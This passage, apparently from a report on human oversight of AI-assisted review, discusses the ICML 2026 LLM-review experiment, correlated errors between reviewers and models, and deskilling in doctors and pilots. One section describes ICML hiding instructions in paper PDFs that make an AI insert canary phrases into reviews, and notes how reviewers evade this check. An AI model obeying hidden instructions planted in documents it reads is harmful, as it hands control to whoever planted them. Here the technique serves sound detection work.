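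Then, for about three months in mid-2023, the city used the model to screen all incoming applications. Investigations mostly increased, but they were about as likely as before to uncover a problem. The bias returned, but now Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city abandoned the model that November.

The model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare the pilot only with earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different. Lighthouse Reports found the drop in performance hard to explain, though the threshold for flagging was probably too low. If caseworkers had kept screening a random fifth of applications, the city could have told whether the model or the applicants had changed.

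*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, still states that the model can assess applications better than staff can. The entry also describes the pilot as under way and says a decision will follow once it ends, so the claim predates the results. The register lists the model as out of use.

### The ICML 2026 experiment

The largest comparison of reviewers under different AI rules comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers judge one another's papers. ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Peer review is a close analogy to file-based oversight because in both, experts read a document, look for faults, write a finding and help decide the outcome, usually under time pressure.

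The conference used two rules for large language models (LLMs). The conservative rule banned them except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative rule, and reviewers stated which rule they preferred. In the ICML policy, the organisers told participants in advance that they might randomise some assignments. They also hid each reviewer's rule from the authors, the other reviewers and the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews.

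Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report two randomised comparisons:

- **By paper.** The authors of 16,877 papers had accepted the permissive rule. The organisers moved a random 10% of these papers (1,686) to the conservative rule and left 15,191 as they were.
- **By reviewer.** Among reviewers who were willing to follow either rule and whose papers all allowed the permissive one, the organisers randomly gave 1,008 the conservative rule and 912 the permissive rule. Kim and colleagues then compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

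| Measure | Papers under the conservative rule | Papers under the permissive rule | Same paper: permissive reviewers minus conservative reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

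Review length was the only measure that differed reliably in both comparisons. Reviews of papers under the permissive rule received slightly higher quality ratings, but about half of that advantage disappeared once Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, and ratings did not differ between reviewers of the same paper. Length is also a questionable guide to quality, since evaluators in an earlier experiment cited by Kim and colleagues gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information.

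The trial did not measure how long reviews took. In an anonymous survey after the review process had ended, 76.3% of reviewers who had used an LLM said it saved them time, and 12.5% said it took them extra time. This is weak evidence that LLMs save time, because it relies on the impressions of people who chose to use the tool, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

The experiment is good evidence about the effects of a rule but weaker evidence about the effects of AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. Of the 732 survey respondents under the conservative rule, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM. Under the permissive rule, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% had used one for something the rule prohibited. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews by reviewers randomly assigned to the conservative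 rule as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those by reviewers under the permissive rule.

Kim and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking can't by itself explain the tiny effects, since the rule did change how many reviewers used AI. But the possible effect of AI use depends on the size of that change. The gap in AI use between the groups was 69 percentage points in the survey, but about 13 by Pangram's estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the rule's effect on a score was about −0.07 to 0.07. If the rule affected scores only by changing AI use, dividing those limits by the gap gives a rough range for the effect of using AI. AI use changes a score by at most about 0.1 points using the survey's figure, but could change it by about half a point in either direction using Pangram's. Half a point is a lot when the standard deviation between papers is about 0.7.

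The experiment also had no independent record of which papers were sound. AI could have helped reviewers find some errors and caused them to miss others while average scores stayed equal. Planting flaws in some papers would have made it possible to check which errors reviewers caught. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. All four conference program chairs are among the paper's authors, so the people who designed the rules also evaluated them.

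### How ICML caught reviewers using AI

To detect AI use, the organisers added instructions to each paper's PDF that an AI would read but a person wouldn't normally see. The instructions told the AI to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If both phrases turned up in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to an AI and copied its answer. The organisers checked every match by hand in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and mentioned them. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews under the conservative rule at 1 in 10,000.

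*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. ICML requires many authors to review other papers in return for submitting their own, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on that basis. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the 795 reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. All 506 had asked for the no-AI rule or agreed to follow either of ICML's two rules on AI.

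Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method may catch only the most careless users. A reviewer can escape it by finding and deleting the instructions, rewriting the AI's text, or asking the AI questions without uploading the PDF. It also can't detect someone who asks an AI what to think of a paper and writes the review in their own words, the kind of use that would most damage an independent benchmark. Some AI models ignore the instructions, although most followed them more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and some survey respondents already considered it obsolete.

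The hidden instructions exposed about 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the conservative rule, who made up about 63% of all reviewers. In the survey, which excluded the people already caught, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. Pangram classified about half of the reviews under the conservative rule as partly or wholly AI-written, but that figure may be too high because detectors make mistakes and some reviewers may have used a grammar checker that the rule tolerated. The true share of rule-breakers is unknown, but it was probably several times the share the organisers caught.

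Before the conference, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) surveyed past reviewers and concluded in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that rule-breaking would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". They expected fewer problems because most reviewers would choose the conservative rule. Only 74 people answered the relevant survey, and the organisers warned that respondents might give answers that made them look good.

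Covert AI use in the AI-free track makes the measured effect of AI smaller than its real effect. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of violations without AI and 20% with it. If 22.5% of the supposedly unassisted reviewers secretly use it, their group will miss 27.75%, and the measured benefit of the AI will shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.75. If half of them use it, the measured benefit will be 5 points. When the AI makes reviewers worse, covert use hides part of the harm.

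An oversight body has more control than a conference whose reviewers work on their own computers. It can give the AI-free track machines that block AI tools and log what staff open. It could also copy ICML's hidden instructions, but only in working copies, because the original case files may later serve as evidence. Staff could still use AI on their phones and home computers.

Reviewers who broke the rules often mentioned too many papers, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed, which suggests some simpler precautions. A manager who expects the AI-free track to finish as many cases as the assisted one gives staff a reason to cheat, so the body should set a lower quota for it. The body should also list the permitted tools by name, including search engines and grammar checkers, many of which now have AI built in. During the trial, it can ask staff anonymously whether they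 have used AI on unassisted cases. At ICML, asking this revealed far more rule-breaking than the hidden instructions did.

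## When both tracks make the same mistakes

A reviewer on the AI-free track who secretly uses AI will tend to repeat its mistakes, but the two tracks can also get the same cases wrong when everyone follows the rules. An oversight body learns of an AI mistake only if the AI-free review gets the case right. Shared mistakes therefore make the AI look more accurate than it is, and violations that both reviews miss go unnoticed.

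### What a second review adds

Let p₁ be the share of real violations that AI-assisted review misses and p₂ the share that unaided review misses. If the misses are unrelated, both reviews will miss p₁ × p₂ of the violations. Otherwise the share also depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when a miss by one review makes a miss by the other no more and no less likely, and 1 when both reviews miss exactly the same violations:

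P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The second term is the covariance of the misses, which equals their correlation times their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each review misses 10% of violations, 1% will get past both when the misses are unrelated, and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. The table applies the formula to 1,000 violations.

| Correlation (ρ) | Violations both reviews miss | Violations only one review misses |
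|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The tracks disagree only about the violations in the last column. When ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the disagreements fall by half, but the AI-assisted track still misses 100 violations. A manager who judged the AI by how often the tracks disagree would think it had improved.

An unaided reviewer can be much less accurate than the AI on average and still add a lot, as long as the body follows up every violation that either review reports. This means it will also have to follow up the false alarms from both reviews. Suppose the AI misses 10% of violations. If the unaided reviewer misses 30%, but those misses are unrelated to the AI's, the two reviews together miss 3%. A reviewer who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, would leave 5.5% undetected.

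### Estimating what both reviews missed

If two reviews cover the same files, capture–recapture can estimate how many violations both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has tags. If 60% of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about 60% of the fish.

For an oversight body, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of violations the two reviews found, and m the number that both found. The share of the second review's violations that the first also found, m/n₂, estimates the share of all violations that the first review found, n₁/N. Solving for the total gives:

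N = n₁n₂/m

Suppose there are 200 real violations, and the AI-assisted track finds 160 while the AI-free track finds 120. If the misses are unrelated, the AI-free track should find about 60% of the 160, for an overlap of about 96. The formula then correctly gives a total of 160 × 120 / 96 = 200. Together the tracks find 184 different violations, so the body can correctly conclude that neither found the other 16.

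Now suppose the tracks tend to miss the same violations, and the overlap is 115. The formula gives an estimated total of 167 violations. The tracks found 165 different violations, so the estimate implies that only 2 were missed by both, when the true number is 35. The correlation between the tracks' misses is about 0.48. The two lists would not reveal the error, because the same counts could come from 167 violations with unrelated misses or from 200 with correlated ones.

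False alarms distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If each track in the 96-overlap example also reported 20 violations that weren't real, and none of these matched, the formula would give about 262. Staff should therefore confirm each reported violation before counting it.

A body can measure the correlation directly by planting known violations in some files, provided neither track can tell that they were planted. In the example with an overlap of 115, both tracks would miss about 17 or 18 of 100 planted violations, compared with 8 if their misses were unrelated. But people can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, and the most dangerous shared misses may be of kinds nobody has thought of.

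### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at once. Airbus put two separately written programs in the A310's flap controls, but these only compared their results and disconnected the system if the results differed.

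Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

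Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 126 times, given each program's failure rate. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Shared training at one university can't explain these faults, because every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced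 real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee had given this idea a mathematical form in 1985. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programmers picked at random will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs:

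average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate at which two programmers would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so even programmers who never communicate will fail together more often than that.

The same applies to reviewers. Suppose 80% of violations are easy, and 2% of reviewers miss each one, while 20% are hard, and 42% of reviewers miss each one. The average miss rate is 10%. Two reviewers who have never met will both miss 0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42², or about 3.6% of violations, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Keeping the reviewers further apart can't reduce this figure, but replacing one with a reviewer who finds different cases hard can, because the variance in the formula then becomes a covariance between what each kind of reviewer finds hard.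 That covariance may be small or even negative, which is the best argument for pairing an AI with a person.

The experiment drew heavy criticism from supporters of N-version programming, who blamed its results on poor development methods and inadequate testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They add that a NASA-led group reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

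Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's results. On average, a single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.000001 of inputs.

A body that needs very high reliability can't establish independence by testing. Butler and Finelli make this point about software whose failure could kill in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two reviews each miss 1% of violations, they will both miss 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. To support that figure by the rule of three, a body would have to put about 30,000 known violations through both reviews without a joint miss, and few bodies will have that many.

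### Language models that err together

An understaffed oversight body might try to get its second opinion from another company's AI. Second versions of a program are now so cheap that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But recent measurements suggest that different language models make many of the same errors.

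Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

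Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to the other models in their study. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and still found more shared failure than chance would produce. To predict which pairs fail together, they used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns two models' writing had in common. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore cut shared failure beyond chance roughly in half, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams chosen this way perform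 better.

Models also make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went against it.

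*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

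Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on such tasks. That supports using human reviewers, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the answers counted as correct were the majority view of the same group of people.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Smaller open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models.

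Putting these averages into the formula for joint errors gives a rough comparison:

| Two reviewers | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models (92% right each, ρ = 0.56) | about 4.8% | about 6.5% |
| A leading model and an open-weight model (92% and 66% right, ρ = 0.07) | about 3.6% | about 35% |

Pairing with the weaker partner leaves fewer shared errors, but someone has to settle five times as many disagreements. An oversight body that pairs an AI with fallible human reviewers may face a similar trade-off.

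A single correlation figure can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on up to 20% of items, choosing items where a group of judges with a known weakness had already supported the wrong response. The majority decisions became less reliable, but the correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, making the judges look more independent. An oversight body should therefore check for shared errors separately in each important kind of violation.

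All of these studies compare AI models with one another, mostly on short test questions. None measures how often an AI and a trained examiner miss the same violation in a real file, which is the correlation that matters most for an AI-free track. An oversight body would have to measure that itself.

### How reviewers come to share the AI's errors

People and AI systems probably find different cases hard to begin with, but working with AI can make reviewers' errors more like the AI's, even on cases they decide without seeing its output.

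Training is one way both tracks can come to make the same mistakes. Engstrom and Ho warn that adjudicators who have learned to concentrate on the kinds of error flagged by Insight, the disability-claims tool, may overlook other kinds even when it is switched off. They do not measure this effect, but it is plausible, because staff who have had hundreds of warnings about missing medical evidence will learn to look for it.

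A shared checklist can also lead both tracks to make the same mistakes, even if the unaided inspectors have no contact with the tool. Suppose developers built an AI system from the same checklist that unaided inspectors use. If 10% of violations fall outside the list, each track might miss 90% of those and only 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 violations, each track would then miss 135, and both would miss about 83, compared with about 18 if their misses were unrelated. A capture–recapture estimate of the number missed by both would be about 3. Unaided inspectors could read the file and write down their own concerns before turning to the checklist.

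AI may also have prepared the case file, in which case a mistake in a transcript or a sorted list of complaints affects both tracks. The body can prevent this by giving the AI-free track the original recordings and documents, at least for a random sample of its cases.

AI-written submissions are harder to deal with because the regulated firm produces them. A firm's AI might describe a safety system as complete when one component is missing, and the regulator's AI might accept the description because it makes the same wrong assumption. A person reading the fluent, well-organised submission may accept it too. Reviewers need some evidence not written by the firm, such as a site visit, bank records or a statement from a customer.

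Engstrom and Ho propose putting people with long pre-AI experience on the benchmarking team, but this remedy becomes less effective over time because no one can recruit more of them once the tool is in general use. If 6% leave each year, about 54% will remain after ten years and 29% after twenty. Those who stay will also have used the tool for much of their careers. A reviewer who started in 2016 and began using AI in 2026 will have spent half their career using it by 2036.

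A body can slow this process by having some recruits learn the work before they use the AI, or by borrowing reviewers from a similar body that doesn't use the same tool. It can also keep a set of files that predate the AI, with carefully checked findings, though these will become outdated as the law and firms' behaviour change.

The body can test whether its reviewers are becoming more like the AI by giving them a few files each year with violations that the AI is known to miss. If they find a smaller share of these violations over time, they may have adopted the AI's habits. They may also be out of practice, which would call for more unaided work instead of different reviewers.

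### Whether a second check makes people careless

The formula for joint misses treats each review's miss rate as fixed, but people may change how they work when they know that somebody else is checking. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists his three reasons:

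- Common-mode error: an addition meant as a backup can cause the whole system to fail. An extra guard, for example, might be an insider who helps the attackers.
- Social shirking: each guard does less because others are on duty.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take greater risks.

Social shirking could cancel the benefit of a second review. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of violations, but two reviewers who rely on each other miss 30% each. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 9% of violations, which is only one percentage point better than a single reviewer, at the cost of a second salary. With a correlation of 0.2, both will miss 13.2%, which is worse than one reviewer working alone.

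Other specialists disagreed about how far Sagan's argument goes. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that don't affect one another's performance, and thought the point applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended an approach based on risk assessment. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism could make security worse, but not how often it does so in practice.

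In Engstrom and Ho's hold-out design, the unaided reviewer makes the actual decision, and no AI-assisted colleague decides the same file. That reviewer has less reason to shirk than one who knows that somebody else is reviewing the same file. A body that needs double reviews for capture–recapture can reduce the risk of shirking by mixing those files in with ordinary ones, so that reviewers don't know which cases somebody else will also decide.

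Overcompensation is harder to prevent because it affects the people outside the track. Managers may accept a weaker AI tool, or give AI-assisted staff more files, because they believe the AI-free track will find any mistakes. If the track covers 1% of cases, the other 99% get no unaided review.

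## How unaided skill fades

An AI-free track works only while its staff can still do the job without AI, and people who use AI on most of their cases may lose that ability. Researchers have looked for this loss in doctors, airline pilots and volunteers in online experiments, with mixed results.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the cure as straightforward in principle, because people who once had the skill can practise it again.

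Newcomers who start with the tool have no unaided skill to return to, a problem some specialists in medical education call "never-skilling". An oversight body would have to teach them the work from the beginning, and it would need someone who could still teach it. Deskilling is also easier to notice than never-skilling, according to *AI as Teammate*, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. But an oversight body will see this decline only if it tested its staff without AI before the tool arrived.

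Comparing people's scores before and after they use AI can still mislead. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the difference between how well people decide once the algorithm is gone and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. Suppose a trainee examiner working unaided finds 60% of violations before a year of using AI and 65% afterward. If a year of unaided work would have raised the figure to 75%, the skilling effect is minus 10 percentage points, even though the trainee improved. The paper describes the evidence for deskilling as "nascent" and how to measure deskilling as an open question.

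### Colonoscopies in Poland

The most discussed field study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish endoscopy centres after they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

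Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months or so before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without the software, or 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

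Patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But Budzyń and colleagues could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and in 37% of cases the reason for the examination was unknown.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. But the doctors' total workload may have risen much less, because these figures leave out the screening examinations that had stopped. The change in the kind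 of patient is harder to rule out as an explanation.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other published objections. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and two secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which critics found hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The first, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as in the main outcome, so it gives little reason to doubt the result. The second, the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 and 0.063). If the doctors did get worse, they probably missed more of the less dangerous growths.

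The drop also varied by sex and by centre. Among the five female doctors the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The centres that started with the highest rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

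Some later writers have overstated the study's strength. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that the examinations "were randomly assigned" and that the study reveals harm to doctors' abilities. Examinations were randomly assigned to use the software or not after it was introduced, but the finding about skill comes from a non-randomised comparison of two periods.

Whatever caused the drop, the Polish figures show a limit of hold-out sets. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so it seemed to help. But before it arrived, they had found them in 28.4%. An oversight body can use a hold-out set to compare its staff's current work with and without AI, but it can't tell whether it does better than it did before it had AI unless it measured its unaided work beforehand.

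### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The outcome this time was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

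| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards. The Polish study's odds ratio, 0.69, lies below both intervals, so any loss among the Norwegian doctors was probably smaller on this measure. The two studies used different measures, though, and if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small growths, a count of polyps of 5 millimetres or more might not have shown the decline.

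The trial also had no group of doctors who never used the software. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and trainees normally improve in that time, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held up over three years of AI use and that the better doctors improved faster, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that learning over time could have hidden deskilling in that study too.

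Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may last only while people are using the tool, which would reconcile the results. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were also using the software, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. This fits the Polish team's view that people who rely on such a tool become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they merely expected AI support.

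If that explanation is right, it is a bigger problem for the benchmark than for the fallback. Reviewers usually get hold-out cases in the middle of AI-assisted work, as in Poland, while a long outage resembles the Norwegian third phase. They may need some time away from the tool before their unaided work reflects their ability.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded significant errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude or missing a point on the route by more than 3 nautical miles.

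| Task without the usual automation | Kind of skill | Attempts with a significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival | Hand and eye | 2% |
| Keeping to altitude during arrival | Hand and eye | 10% |
| Keeping to speed during arrival | Hand and eye | 15% |
| Setting the final approach course | Thinking | 25% |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning a landing | Thinking | 38% |
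| Recognising the point at which to abandon a landing | Thinking | 44% |

Only two of the 16 pilots said they sometimes practised with all the aids off, yet the group's control of the aircraft was mostly intact. Their navigation was much worse. The pilots could still tune the radio beacons and fly to them, but many lost track of where they were and what came next. Only one completed the whole navigation exercise without a significant error.

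Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally report the failures. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, 5 of the 16 pilots did not check it against the others in the cockpit, and all 5 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such failures in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

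The researchers asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep or lose their skills depending on how closely they follow what the automation is doing. But they tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that had always flown by hand. Some of the weak navigators may never have been much better, and pilots whose minds wander may make errors for other reasons.

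Pilots did some of their worst hand flying when part of the automation was still on. When they abandoned a landing while steering by hand with the throttle and guidance systems on, they missed their target speed in 12 of 32 attempts. When they also flew without the guidance display, they missed it in only 2 of 32. An examiner who works with half of an AI tool switched off might be similarly confused about which tasks the tool is still doing.

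Studies that measured hand flying more finely have found more erosion. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work, so other differences between them may contribute. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, also found that recent hand flying influenced performance, particularly control of airspeed, while long-term experience did not. These results differ from those of Casner and colleagues partly because a pilot can drift noticeably off the ideal path without making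 an error large enough for them to count.

These findings weaken Engstrom and Ho's suggestion that people with long experience from before the AI was introduced should do the benchmarking. If reviewers resemble pilots, recent unaided practice matters more than long past experience.

Managers can't rely on staff to know whether their own skills have faded. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots who thought their instrument skills were still strong flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and performed all five below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate.

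### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online volunteers. Some worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others without it. The researchers then removed the AI, without warning in the first experiment, and everyone did three more problems alone.

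| Experiment | People analysed | Correct alone, after using AI | Correct alone, no AI throughout | Problems skipped (AI group against control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% against 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% against 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% against 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. The second experiment instead used an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems no longer was.

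How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers got 65% right afterwards. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%, and those who ignored the AI got 89%. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for less help may already have been more capable or determined.

These experiments measure something closer to effort and lost practice than to forgetting, since a quarter of an hour is too short to forget fractions. The control group had just worked through the earlier problems, while many AI users had not. The volunteers' pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues also tested them immediately, so the effect might be gone by the next day. For a regulator, the results apply most directly to staff who switch between assisted and unassisted files in the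 same afternoon.

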